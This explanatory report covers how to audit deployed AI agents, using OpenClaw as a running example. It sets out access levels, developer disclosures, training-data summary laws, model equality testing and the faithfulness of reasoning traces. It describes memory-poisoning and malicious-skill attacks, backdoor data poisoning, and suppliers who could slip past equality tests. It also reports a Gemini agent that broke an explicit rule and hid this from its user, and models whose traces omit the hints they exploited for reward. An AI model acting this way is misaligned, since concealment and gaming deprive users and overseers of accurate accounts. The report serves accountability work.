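# Auditing deployed AI agents: transparency and accountability when agent and model are opaque

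## The parts of a deployed agent and who can see each one

An AI agent is a language model inside software that lets it take actions, such as sending messages, editing files or making payments. The model is a neural network that, on its own, only produces text. That text depends on the model's parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers adjusted during training. The software around the model, called the harness, carries out some of the text as instructions and feeds the results back to the model, so that together they can work through a task with many steps.

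Auditing an agent means establishing from evidence what it did, whether it followed the rules that applied, and who is responsible. An auditor of ordinary software can read the code and the records, but an agent's code explains only part of its behaviour. Nobody can read the model's weights the way they read code, and several companies and people may each hold part of the remaining evidence.

### How an agent answers an email

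A small shop might use an agent to answer customers' emails. When a customer writes to ask where a parcel is, the harness receives the message and assembles a prompt from the shop's standing instructions (be polite, never disclose another customer's details), a list of available tools, notes from earlier conversations, and the email itself. The harness then sends the prompt to the model, which gets no other text for this step.

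The model may begin with a reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards an answer or action. It then produces a tool call, a structured request to look up the order. The model cannot look anything up itself, so the harness runs the database query and puts the result into a new prompt. From this prompt, the model drafts a reply and requests the email tool, and the harness sends the message. The harness may also save a note to memory, such as "this customer prefers short answers", which can enter the prompt the next time the customer writes.

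The model has no memory between calls and sees only what the harness includes in each prompt. The agent's behaviour therefore depends on each prompt as well as on the weights, and an early mistake can affect everything after it. For this reason, Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Transparency in Agentic AI* that the risks of agents lie in a whole sequence of steps. They point out that most methods for explaining AI systems cover a single prediction.

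### OpenClaw and its default powers

These parts are easy to see in OpenClaw because anyone can read its code. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 as a free, open-source personal assistant. Its operator is the person or organisation that starts the agent and can stop it. The operator installs OpenClaw on a computer, connects it to a model and talks to it through WhatsApp, Slack or a similar service. *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), a case study by Singapore's government regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), traces the software to a hobby project that had little security testing before release.

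*Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the system into a gateway, a runtime, tools, skills and persistent sessions. The gateway runs continuously and, according to *The trust boundary* in OpenClaw's documentation, holds the connections to messaging services, the configuration and the credentials. The runtime runs the cycle of prompt, model call and tool call. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* lists the steps of each run as receiving a message, assembling the context, calling the model, executing tools and saving the session.

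Much of the prompt comes from plain text files in a folder called the workspace. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* lists these files. AGENTS.md holds operating instructions, SOUL.md holds the agent's persona, tone and boundaries, and the harness loads both in every session. MEMORY.md holds long-term notes, and each day has a separate log. The operator and the agent can both edit any of these files. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* includes an invitation for the agent to update that file as it learns and a request to tell the user when it does. The request is only text in the prompt, so no technical barrier stops the agent from changing the file without telling the user.

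Skills are add-on files of instructions or code that teach the agent a task. Users often download them from ClawHub, a public marketplace where other users submit them, and vetting is weak. IMDA cites scans by the security company Koi Security that found 341 malicious skills there on 1 February 2026 and 824 by 16 February.

OpenClaw inherits the privileges of the user account that installed it, so it can open any file that account can open, including those that hold OpenClaw's own stored passwords and access keys. It starts in a workspace folder but can reach files outside it. Sandboxing, which would confine the agent to a closed environment, is off by default. According to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, the agent also runs commands on the host machine by default without asking for approval, which the developers treat as a deliberate choice for a single trusted operator.

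The rules on who may give the agent instructions have become clearer. In May 2026 IMDA warned that an agent in a shared channel might obey any participant. By November 2026, OpenClaw's *Security* described stricter defaults: on an ordinary installation the gateway accepts connections only from its own machine, most chat channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code, and group access is restricted to an allowlist. These settings limit who can talk to the agent but not what it can do for them, since everyone allowed to message an agent with tools shares its authority to use them. If an auditor is told that "the user" gave an instruction, that could therefore mean any of several people.

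### Where the harness and the model run

An agent's harness and model can run in different places, and the location largely settles who holds the evidence. Three arrangements are common.

In a vendor-hosted agent, both the harness and the model run on the vendor's servers. The shop in the example would sign up on a website and write its instructions, and the vendor would do the rest.

A self-hosted agent runs its harness on machines that the operator controls, but it may still call a remote model. OpenClaw usually works this way, with a model such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT. The model supplier (the company that trains or serves the model) then receives the user's messages, along with any files or emails that the harness adds as context. IMDA notes that this can happen without the user's knowledge.

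In a fully self-hosted agent, the model runs on the operator's machines too. This requires expensive hardware and an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, though usually not the training data. In May 2026, OpenClaw's *Local models* recommended at least two top-specification Mac Studios or an equivalent rig, costing about $30,000 or more, for comfortable use. A single 24-gigabyte graphics card would handle only lighter prompts, and slowly. *Local models* also warned that local models run without the filters that suppliers apply to their own services.

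The arrangement can change during a task. OpenClaw's developers advise operators to keep hosted models configured as fallbacks, so an agent that normally uses a local model may switch to a supplier's model when the local machine fails. An auditor therefore cannot tell from the agent's setup alone which model answered a particular email.

### Levels of access

Black-box access means being able only to send inputs and see outputs. White-box access means being able to inspect a model's parameters and the activity inside the network as it processes a prompt.

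Researchers call access between black-box and white-box "grey-box", but they disagree about what it includes. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses the term for a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for access to a deployed system's records, including prompts, logs and traces of tool calls, but not the model's weights. An auditor whose agreement promises "grey-box access" to an agent might therefore receive next-word probabilities but no record of which emails the agent sent.

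*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts training data, source code, documentation and logs in an "outside-the-box" class, separate from white-box access, because a person can hold a model's weights without having any of these, as anyone who downloads an open-weight model does. For the most advanced commercial systems, outside assessors often get only black-box access, and at the developer's discretion. This is a serious limit because black-box tests have proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off.

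The table below sets out what each party is in a position to see. Whether that party keeps a copy is a separate matter.

| Party | Vendor-hosted agent | Self-hosted agent with a remote model | Fully self-hosted agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | Training data, weights, prompts, reasoning trace and actions; consequences only if someone reports them | Training data, weights, prompts and reasoning trace; actions only as requests and as results in later prompts; consequences rarely | Training data and weights; nothing from the run |
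| Harness author | Usually the same company as the model supplier, with the same view | Its own code; nothing from the run | Its own code; nothing from the run |
| Operator | Its own instructions; whatever reasoning and actions the vendor displays; consequences in its own accounts | Prompts, actions and consequences; as much of the reasoning trace as the supplier returns; no weights or training data | Weights, prompts, reasoning trace, actions and consequences; usually no training data |
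| Affected outsider | The consequences that reach them | The consequences that reach them | The consequences that reach them |
| Regulator | Outsiders' reports and what the vendor hands over | Outsiders' reports and what the operator and the supplier each hand over | Outsiders' reports and what the operator hands over; the weights, if the model is public and the regulator knows which one it is |

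When a vendor hosts the agent, a regulator can get most of the evidence from one company. When an operator runs the agent with a remote model, the evidence is split between the operator and the model's supplier. The operator may know that an email caused harm, but only the supplier can examine the model, and it may never learn of the harm. When the operator hosts everything, it holds nearly all the evidence, even though it may be the party under investigation.

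If a fully self-hosted agent runs on an unmodified open-weight model, an outside investigator can download the same model and get white-box access without anyone's permission. The investigator must first find the operator and establish which model the agent used. However the agent is hosted, the person who received the email often has less than black-box access, because they cannot test a stranger's private agent at will.

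### Two layers of opacity

An agent can be opaque because its model is opaque. Even a developer with full white-box access cannot find a line in the weights that corresponds to a rule such as "do not disclose addresses", or look up why the model chose one action over another. Researchers have only partial methods for investigating this.

A deployed agent can also be opaque because outsiders cannot see what it did in a given run. OpenClaw's code is public, so anyone can find out how it assembles a prompt or executes a command, but the code does not show what a particular copy did. According to OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs*, session transcripts are on the operator's disk, where any person or program with access to the files can read them. Everyone else depends on the operator to keep the transcripts and hand them over. The same page suggests deleting old transcripts and logs that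 the operator does not need. IMDA found in May 2026 that OpenClaw by default wrote its logs to a temporary folder that is cleared whenever the computer restarts.

Even the operator may be unable to see some parts of a run. In *Cracking the Claw*, a February 2026 essay on the blog ctolunchnyc, the technology executive Forest Mars points out that when OpenClaw's policy settings keep a tool from the model, the record does not show which setting was responsible. Mars is more concerned about memory. The agent condenses a session into a short statement in MEMORY.md and treats it as fact in later sessions, although the reasoning behind it is gone. This is one practitioner's reading of an early version, and OpenClaw's daily logs do preserve more detail than MEMORY.md. But the agent also writes those logs, so they cannot independently confirm its conclusions.

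The two kinds of opacity make each other worse. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that helps to show this. A company's agent reads customer records, queries an outside service, and drafts and sends an email. A day later, the recipient complains that the email contained confidential details. Suppose the agent was running on OpenClaw. The fault could lie in any of several places.

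The model may have ignored a clear instruction or never received it. OpenClaw shortens long workspace files before adding them to the prompt, with default limits of 20,000 characters per file and 60,000 in total, so a rule saved on disk can be missing from the prompt.

Another possible cause is the agent's memory. IMDA describes an attack that plants two instructions there, one to gather all relevant data in one place when preparing financial reports and the other to export any such collection to an outside backup. Each looks harmless alone, but together they make the agent send confidential data out of the company, perhaps weeks after the attacker planted them. The information could also have come from somebody else's conversation, because an agent running without a sandbox can by default read every session on the same gateway.

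A skill may have contained bad instructions, or it may not have been the one the operator intended, since a skill in the workspace overrides others of the same name. The database tool may have returned the wrong customer's record. The transcript might not show whether it did, because OpenClaw lets plugins alter a tool's result before the harness saves it.

To find out whether the model was at fault, an auditor would want to run the same model on the same prompt many times and see how often it disclosed the information. That requires the exact prompt, which the operator may hold, and the exact version of the model, which the supplier may hold. An auditor can learn nothing about this email from the weights alone. With only the prompt, the auditor can narrow the possibilities, for instance by finding that the rule was missing, but cannot establish what the model would have done had the rule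 been there. Each party can then plausibly blame a component it does not control, and an outsider cannot contradict either of them.

### What an audit has to establish

Nian and colleagues distinguish three ideas that people often confuse. Accountability is the goal, and means that someone can determine whether the system complied with its rules and assign responsibility for a violation. A system has auditability if it produces, preserves and makes available enough trustworthy evidence to do this. Auditing is the process of reconstructing what happened, checking it against the rules and assigning responsibility.

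The shop's agent could be auditable even if nobody ever audits it, as long as a complete and protected record exists. Without such a record, an expert could spend weeks on an audit and still reach no verdict, for example because the harness never recorded who approved the email.

Nian and colleagues conclude that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, and they set out five conditions that the system's records must meet. The conclusion follows almost directly from their definition of accountability, which includes the ability to determine compliance. It is less certain under a broader definition, because a rule that made operators pay for all harm their agents cause would require much less knowledge of an agent's inner steps. Such a rule would still require proof that an agent caused the harm and belonged to the person asked to pay.

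After the faulty email, Nian and colleagues ask what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. An audit that is meant to prevent a repetition as well as settle a complaint has to answer a slightly longer list of questions:

- What happened? The answer needs a record of the prompts, tool calls and results, including failed attempts and approvals. The email alone proves only the last step.
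- Why did the agent do it? This requires attribution to a component, whether model, prompt, memory, skill or tool, and for the model it requires some evidence about what influenced its choice.
- How likely is it to happen again? One bad email may be a rare accident or the visible part of a regular pattern, and a single transcript cannot distinguish them.
- Who ran the agent? With a vendor-hosted agent the company's customer records may provide a name. With a self-hosted agent, the recipient may have nothing but an email address.
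- Who answers for it? Nian and colleagues describe a chain of responsibility that runs from the user through the agent, skill and tool to an outside service. Finding the link that failed does not decide who owes the customer a remedy: the author of a faulty skill may be anonymous, and the operator who installed it may have had no practical way of spotting the fault.

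## Reading what developers disclose about the model and the agent

An auditor who receives a complaint about the shop's agent can start with published documents. The companies behind the model and the harness have often described their products, the tests they ran and the data they used. These documents cover a product in general, so they cannot establish what happened to one customer's email, but they can show which failures the companies knew about or tested for beforehand. That helps the auditor decide what to check first.

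### The documents to request first

The model's developer publishes a model card alongside the model. It is usually the shortest of these documents and covers intended uses, known weaknesses and scores on standard tests. If the listed weaknesses include a tendency to lose track of instructions in long prompts, the auditor has a reason to check how long the shop's prompt was. The scores are less useful for investigating the complaint, because the developer did not run those tests with the shop's instructions, memory and tools.

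A system card is longer and covers both the model and the safeguards its supplier puts around it, such as filters on requests. It can establish that the supplier reported a particular result from a particular test, but not that the model is free of failures nobody observed. OpenAI added a caution to this effect to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 9 September, six days after publishing it, so a shop that chose the model on 5 September could not have read the caution. Because suppliers revise these documents, an auditor needs dated copies.

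A training-data summary broadly describes the text, images and other material used to train the model. An auditor may learn from it that the supplier trained on web pages and its own users' conversations, but can rarely tell whether the training data included a particular document.

An agent-specific evaluation, which tests the model inside its harness with tools switched on, is the document most relevant to the email. A tester might hide hostile instructions in a web page, ask the agent to summarise the page, and count how often it obeys them. The result applies to the configuration the tester used, and may not hold if an operator adds a skill or switches off the sandbox.

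This makes such evaluations harder to find for self-hosted agents. The vendor of a hosted agent can test roughly the combination its customers use. With OpenClaw, each operator chooses the model, skills and permissions, and quite possibly nobody has tested that combination. The auditor may then have to ask the operator for test results, or build a copy of the agent and test it.

### What the makers of agents publish

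*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) records what developers had disclosed about 30 prominent agents by 31 December 2025. Of these, 12 are chat applications with agentic tools, 5 are agents that operate a browser or computer, and 13 are platforms on which businesses build agents for their own work. Each agent had to be available to the public, suit general-purpose tasks and be usable without software engineering.

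The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, or 1,350 in total. They used only public information, such as documentation, websites and published papers, and did not test how the agents behaved. A second annotator reviewed every entry. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but 23% responded, and only four of the 30 offered substantive comments.

Eight of the 45 fields concern safety, evaluation and social impact. Across 30 agents that makes 240 entries, and the researchers found no public information for 135 of them (about 56%). They found none for 92 of the other 1,110 entries (about 8%). Developers were therefore fairly open about what their products do but much less open about how safe they are. Business platforms had the largest share of empty safety fields, at 66%, compared with 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat applications.

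The developers of 25 of the 30 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and 23 agents had no information about third-party testing. Only four had agent-specific system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. A case study in the same paper lists only two, ChatGPT Agent and the Gemini product. According to *Further Details* on the AI Agent Index's website, 13 agents, including these four, operated at what the researchers class as frontier levels of autonomy, so nine of the 13 had no published safety evaluation of the agent itself.

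Some of the gap comes from how companies build agents. Most of the 30 agents run on a GPT, Claude or Gemini model, and many of their makers did not train the model they use. Such a company can refer customers to the model's system card, but the supplier wrote that card without testing the company's harness. HubSpot's Breeze adds another party, because customers use it to build business agents on OpenAI's models. Staufer and colleagues point out that HubSpot cannot foresee every way its customers will use Breeze, and that the customers cannot inspect the model.

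The index is less informative about self-hosted agents. Only seven of the 30 have an open-source harness, and OpenClaw, which became widely known in early 2026, is not one of them. The figures are also almost a year old, and some developers may have published more since.

### What a missing document proves

The annotators wrote "None found" when they found nothing, and "None" only when they could confirm that a feature or practice did not exist. An auditor should keep the same distinction, because a company may test its agent thoroughly but keep the results private to avoid helping attackers or competitors, or creating evidence for a future lawsuit. The annotators may also have missed something. They found a published safety framework for only one of the five agents from companies incorporated in China, and warned that the others might comply with such standards without documenting it publicly.

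Model providers also seem to be sharing more information privately. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which follows 13 organisations, describes this trend and notes that recent laws and voluntary commitments encourage it. A regulator may therefore hold test results that the shop and its customers have never seen.

A blank entry should still make an auditor slightly more doubtful, because a company with good results has a commercial reason to publish them. The practical response is to ask for the results, along with the date, the version of the agent and the number of failed runs. A refusal to provide them is more informative than a blank entry.

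Published claims need the same treatment. HubSpot reports that the security firm PacketLabs did penetration testing on Breeze, meaning that PacketLabs tried to break into it. HubSpot has not published the method or the results, so customers can't tell whether Breeze passed.

### Why hidden training data matters to an audit

Without the training data, an auditor investigating a complaint about one email has trouble interpreting even the tests that the supplier publishes. Suppose the supplier reports in its system card that the model protected customers' details in 98% of cases on a public test. If the test questions were in the training data, the model may have learned the answers without learning to protect details in general. An auditor could check by searching the training data for the questions. Without that data, the auditor has to write new questions of similar difficulty and see whether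 the score falls, which takes longer and gives a less certain answer.

Hidden training data also makes it hard to trace a strange behaviour to its source. If the shop's agent sometimes adds an unfamiliar telephone number to its emails, and the number appears nowhere in the prompt, memory or skills, the model may have memorised it from a web page, possibly one that someone planted so that models would learn it. With the training data, the auditor could find the page and perhaps its author. Otherwise the auditor can show that the behaviour occurs but not its source, and cannot warn other developers who used the same page.

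An attacker may need very little text to plant a behaviour. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) found that including about 250 documents with a hidden trigger in the training data was enough to install a backdoor in models of every size tested, up to 13 billion parameters. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and a subtler behaviour might be harder to plant. Still, the experiment shows that an accurate summary of the largest datasets could give no hint of a problem.

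Gaps in what the training data covers are a more ordinary concern. OpenAI describes the training data for GPT-6 Astra as multilingual, with strong English coverage and "substantial representation" of the EU's official languages. A shop in Malta cannot tell from this how reliably the model will understand a complaint in Maltese, so it would have to test the model on such complaints.

### Open weights and open data

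The developer of an open-weight model may disclose no more about its training data than the supplier of a closed model does. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which has scored the companies behind the largest models since 2023, provides some evidence on this. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators covering topics such as data, model details and effects after release.

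Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave companies an average score of 41 out of 100, down 17 points from the previous year. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. Scores fell partly because the researchers added indicators and raised the standard for several others. But companies also cooperated less, with 30% of those contacted agreeing to submit a report, compared with 74% in 2024.

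The five developers of open-weight models outscored the eight others on average, but DeepSeek scored only 32 and Alibaba 26. Training data remained one of the weakest areas across the group. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for basic information about the model, including its size and architecture.

A few developers publish the training data as well as the weights, so an auditor can search the data directly. They include the French company Pleias, the Swiss AI Initiative with its Apertus models, and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit, with its OLMo models.

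Ai2's OLMoTrace makes such a search practical (Liu et al., 2025). The user enters a passage written by an OLMo model, and the tool looks for parts of it that appear word for word in the model's training data, which contains more than four trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The search takes only a few seconds because the data is indexed in advance.

The tool first finds the longest matching stretches. It then discards the common ones, since a phrase such as "thank you for your email" would match too many documents to be useful. It retrieves some of the documents containing each remaining stretch and ranks them by how closely they relate to the whole conversation. In the unfamiliar telephone number example, the auditor might find the web page within seconds.

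A match shows that the words appear in a training document, but not that the document caused the model to write them, as Liu and colleagues caution. The tool also misses training text that the model has paraphrased. An agent's model may instead have copied the words from its prompt, where the harness had put a customer's message or a tool's result, so the auditor should check the prompt first. The method can't be used on the GPT, Claude and Gemini models behind most commercial agents, because their suppliers keep their training data private.

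### What suppliers have to publish in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of any general-purpose AI model on the EU market, including open-source models, to publish a summary of the model's training content. Most agents run on general-purpose models. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, enforcement began on 2 August 2026, and a provider that fails to comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

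Providers must publish a summary of their training data using the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). They report the amount of each kind of data in very broad ranges, and name any public dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its kind. For material they gathered from the web, they list the top 10% of domains by amount of content taken. Smaller companies can give a shorter list.

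The template does not require developers to disclose the exact mix of sources or list individual works. It also leaves out material that a model receives while running, unless the model learns from it. The summary therefore does not cover the memory files, skills and customer records that shape an agent's behaviour.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is a seven-page example of the completed template. The table lists some of its main entries.

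| Information requested | OpenAI's answer | What an auditor still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | More than 10 trillion tokens, the highest range | The actual amount and the share from each source |
| Large public datasets | Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages | Which of the archive's many editions OpenAI used |
| Most relevant web domains | Types of site, such as patent repositories and government resources | The name of any site |
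| Private data from other third parties | Data "spanning a diverse set of domains and contexts" | The third parties and the content |
| Data from users | Interactions with products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to opt-outs and other controls | How much OpenAI used and what it was for |
| Models that generated training data | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, and unnamed internal and third-party models | The identity of the unnamed models |

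OpenAI confirms that it may have trained the model on people's conversations with ChatGPT, and it names its web crawler, GPTBot, so website owners can check their records for its visits. But under domains, OpenAI lists categories instead of the names the form calls for. The Commission's notice refers to a "summarised narrative form" for this information, which gives OpenAI some room to argue that categories are enough. The form itself is clearer and gives "example.com" as a sample answer.

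*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (August 2026), from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, reported that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. It also found that many summaries were hard to find and that most providers that relied on Common Crawl did not say which edition they used.

In its later, ongoing survey, *GPAI Training Transparency*, the AI Accountability Lab has found 80 public summaries of training content and graded 64. It found none for another 46 models that it believes need one. GPT-6 Astra received C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness. The best grades went mostly to developers with open data, including Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative, while the open-weight DeepSeek-V4 received D+ on both counts. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and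 Gahntz, 2026) sets out the grading method. The grades reflect one group's reading of the law, and the Commission's AI Office decides whether a summary complies.

That office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, and the Commission contacted developers that had not published a summary. The prospect of enforcement may already have had some effect, since the first version of OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, three days before the office gained its powers.

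### California's shorter summaries

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. Under *Civil Code section 3111*, the developer of a generative AI system available to Californians must post a "high-level summary" of the datasets used to develop it. The law lists twelve items for the summary, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, whether the datasets contain copyrighted or personal material, and the dates of collection. The law does not define "high-level" and provides no compliance mechanism, as Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* notes.

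OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all of the company's systems in a few paragraphs and names no dataset. OpenAI discloses that it uses public data, data from partners, information from users and synthetic data, and that some of it may be under copyright or contain personal information. An auditor examining GPT-6 Astra would learn almost nothing specific to that model. The law allows for more disclosure than this, and the law firm Goodwin (2026) describes Anthropic's document as more structured than OpenAI's.

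Comparing a vague document with another can show an auditor what to ask the developer. In its California disclosure, OpenAI says it started collecting data in about 2018. In the EU summary for GPT-6 Astra, it dates the data it crawled to between about March 2013 and May 2026. OpenAI did not exist in 2013, so the earlier date may refer to pages that somebody else collected, or to the age of the pages. An auditor could not tell which from the documents and would need to ask OpenAI.

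The California law may not survive in its present form. xAI, the developer of Grok, sued to stop the state from enforcing it. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reported in March that a federal judge had refused to block enforcement while the case proceeds. xAI appealed, and on 18 November it asked the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, to reverse the ruling. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) found no published decision as of 28 November.

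A court can demand far more detail than either law, although the answers may still be incomplete. In a copyright case against it, Meta disclosed only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period as training material. The judge called that number "rather fanciful", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*.

### Checking which model is running

All of these documents describe a named model, so they are relevant to the complaint only if that model answered the email. The name in the agent's settings may not establish this, because suppliers commonly offer a general name that points to the current version, along with longer names for fixed versions. Requesting a fixed version is called version pinning. If the shop's operator did not pin the version, the supplier may have replaced the model between the email and the audit without any change to the shop's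 settings.

Disclosures can also leave the exact model version unclear. OpenAI's EU summary for GPT-6 Astra also covers "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", so an auditor can use it to identify only the model family. The best evidence of the exact version would be the identifier that the supplier returned with each response, if the supplier returns one and the harness saves it.

Pinning has limits too, because the operator has to trust the supplier to honour it. A company that serves a model might store the weights at lower numerical precision to save money, which can alter the answers. It might also change a filter or a hidden instruction, or fine-tune the model (train it further on new examples). It could make any of these changes without changing the model's name.

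If the agent is fully self-hosted, the auditor can check the model more directly by computing a cryptographic hash of the weights file and comparing it with the hash of the developer's original. A hash is a short code that would almost certainly change if the file changed. A match shows that the operator has an unmodified copy, but not that the agent used this copy on the day of the email, particularly if the operator had set up a remote model as a fallback.

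When the model runs on someone else's servers, an auditor can only compare its answers with those of a trusted copy. A single difference proves little, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) therefore send a fixed set of prompts to the service several times, send the same prompts to a reference copy of the model that they run themselves, and compare the two collections of answers.

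Their test measures how similar two answers to the same prompt are by lining them up and counting the positions at which they agree. It then combines three averages:

difference = (similarity within the service's answers) + (similarity within the reference answers) − 2 × (similarity between the two collections)

If both collections come from the same model, an answer from the service should resemble a reference answer about as much as it resembles another answer from the service. The terms then cancel, and the result is close to zero. Suppose instead that two answers from the service agree at 22 positions on average, two reference answers agree at 20, and a service answer and a reference answer agree at only 15. The result is 22 + 20 − (2 × 15) = 12. To find out whether chance could explain this, the auditor can pool all the answers, divide them at random into two groups many times, and count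 how often the result is at least as large.

Gao and colleagues tried the test on models they had altered, for instance by reducing their precision or fine-tuning them. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning that it detected a typical alteration in about three attempts out of four. In the summer of 2024 they tested 31 commercial endpoints, each one company's service for one of four open-weight Llama models from Meta. Eleven gave answers that differed statistically from those of the weights Meta had released.

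The test detects a difference but does not identify its cause, which might be a lower-precision number format, a software error or another model, so the result does not show that any company deceived its customers. It also does not measure whether the altered model is worse or more dangerous. A service that passes may still have changed in a way the test missed, and a dishonest supplier could recognise the test prompts and send only those to the genuine model.

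The test also needs reference answers, which anyone with enough hardware can produce for an open-weight model. Only OpenAI has the weights for GPT-6 Astra, a closed model, so an outsider can compare the service only with its own earlier answers. That comparison may reveal a change but cannot show which version matches the system card. A vendor-hosted agent is even harder to test because the auditor may be unable to reach the model without the harness adding instructions and memories to every prompt.

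Timing is another obstacle, because answers collected during the audit come from the model running at that time. To show that the model had changed since the agent sent the faulty email, an auditor would also need answers from around that day. An operator can prepare for this by running the same prompts at regular intervals and keeping the results.

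## Working out why an agent took an action

Once an auditor knows which model was running, they can try to work out why the agent acted as it did. Suppose the shop's agent refunds a customer €400 for a parcel that arrived safely, although the shop's rules forbid this. The cause might be the customer's email, a note in the agent's memory, a wrong result from the order database, or a tendency the model learned in training.

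There are four main ways to find out why an agent took an action, each needing more access than the last. An auditor can ask the agent afterwards, which takes only a conversation. The auditor can also read the agent's reasoning trace if someone kept it and will hand it over. Rerunning the task with one input changed requires the original prompt and a working copy of the agent. Inspecting the model's internal activity requires the weights.

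The agent's answers and its trace explain its actions in words, and these explanations can be wrong. An explanation is faithful if the reason it gives is the one that drove the action. If the trace gives a lost parcel as the reason for the refund, but the agent would have paid anyway because the email demanded it, the trace is unfaithful. Faithfulness doesn't depend on whether the explanation sounds sensible or the decision was good.

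Researchers cannot compare an explanation directly with the model's actual reasoning, which is hard to interpret. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) explains that they usually look for inconsistent behaviour instead. A model might change its answer because of a hint in the prompt, for example, and then justify the new answer on other grounds. ("Chain of thought" is another name for the reasoning trace.)

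### Asking the agent

The model has no memory between calls, so it cannot recall requesting the refund. When the auditor asks why it did, it generates an explanation that fits whatever the harness puts in the new prompt, perhaps the earlier conversation and tool results. If the harness has dropped the original trace by then, the explanation is based on the same records the auditor has.

The wording of the question can also affect the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites research by Sharma and colleagues in which five leading AI assistants consistently shifted towards answers that users suggested. An auditor who asks "Did the customer's email trick you?" may get a yes only because the question suggests it. It is safer to ask an open question in several fresh conversations and compare the answers.

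An agent's message to its user can also differ from the trace it wrote while working. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes an agent, built from an official Google tutorial, that received an unexpected result from a tool. Its trace mentioned an explicit rule in its instructions and the option of refusing, which would have followed the rule. The agent broke the rule anyway and concealed this in its message to the user.

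The agent's answer is still useful as a lead. It may point to a line in a memory file that the auditor overlooked, and the auditor can then check whether that line was in the prompt.

### Getting hold of the reasoning trace

A trace has a clear advantage over a later explanation because the model wrote it before acting. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) gives another reason to read it: developers train reasoning models mainly on their final answers, so a trace may contain things that training discourages in the answer, including an intention to misbehave.

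Young found a large difference of this kind in 12 open-weight models that answered multiple-choice questions containing a hint. When the hint changed the answer, a keyword search found some acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. The figures for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B were 93% and zero. The search was crude, since a trace can contain the word "professor" without stating that a professor's opinion affected the answer, but the gap appeared in every model.

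The auditor may not be able to get the full trace. The programmer Simon Willison noted that when Anthropic released Claude 4 in 2025, it used a smaller model to summarise longer traces, which Anthropic said affected only around 5% of cases. Google removed the detailed reasoning from Gemini, and VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* reported complaints from developers who had used that reasoning to find where a model went wrong. Policies vary between suppliers and change over time, so the auditor has to ask what the supplier returned on the day of the refund.

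A summary adds a second source of error. If it does not mention the customer's email, the auditor cannot tell whether the model left the email out of its reasoning or the summariser left it out of the summary. The operator of a fully self-hosted agent can avoid this problem by saving the complete trace.

Some of a model's reasoning may never appear as text. In September 2026, Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* relayed a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use a technique called recurrent depth, which lets it work outside the usual step-by-step reasoning. The more a model reasons this way, the less of its reasoning even a complete trace can capture.

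### How often traces leave out the reason

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known experiments on faithfulness, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They added one of six kinds of hint, each pointing to a particular answer, to multiple-choice questions from two standard tests. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, and a faithful trace should have mentioned that. According to Young, Claude's traces mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%.

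Unfaithful traces tended to be longer than faithful ones, so an auditor should not take a detailed trace as a sign of honesty. The rate was lower still, under 2%, when reinforcement learning had led models to exploit hints for reward. (In reinforcement learning, a program scores the model's work and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common.)

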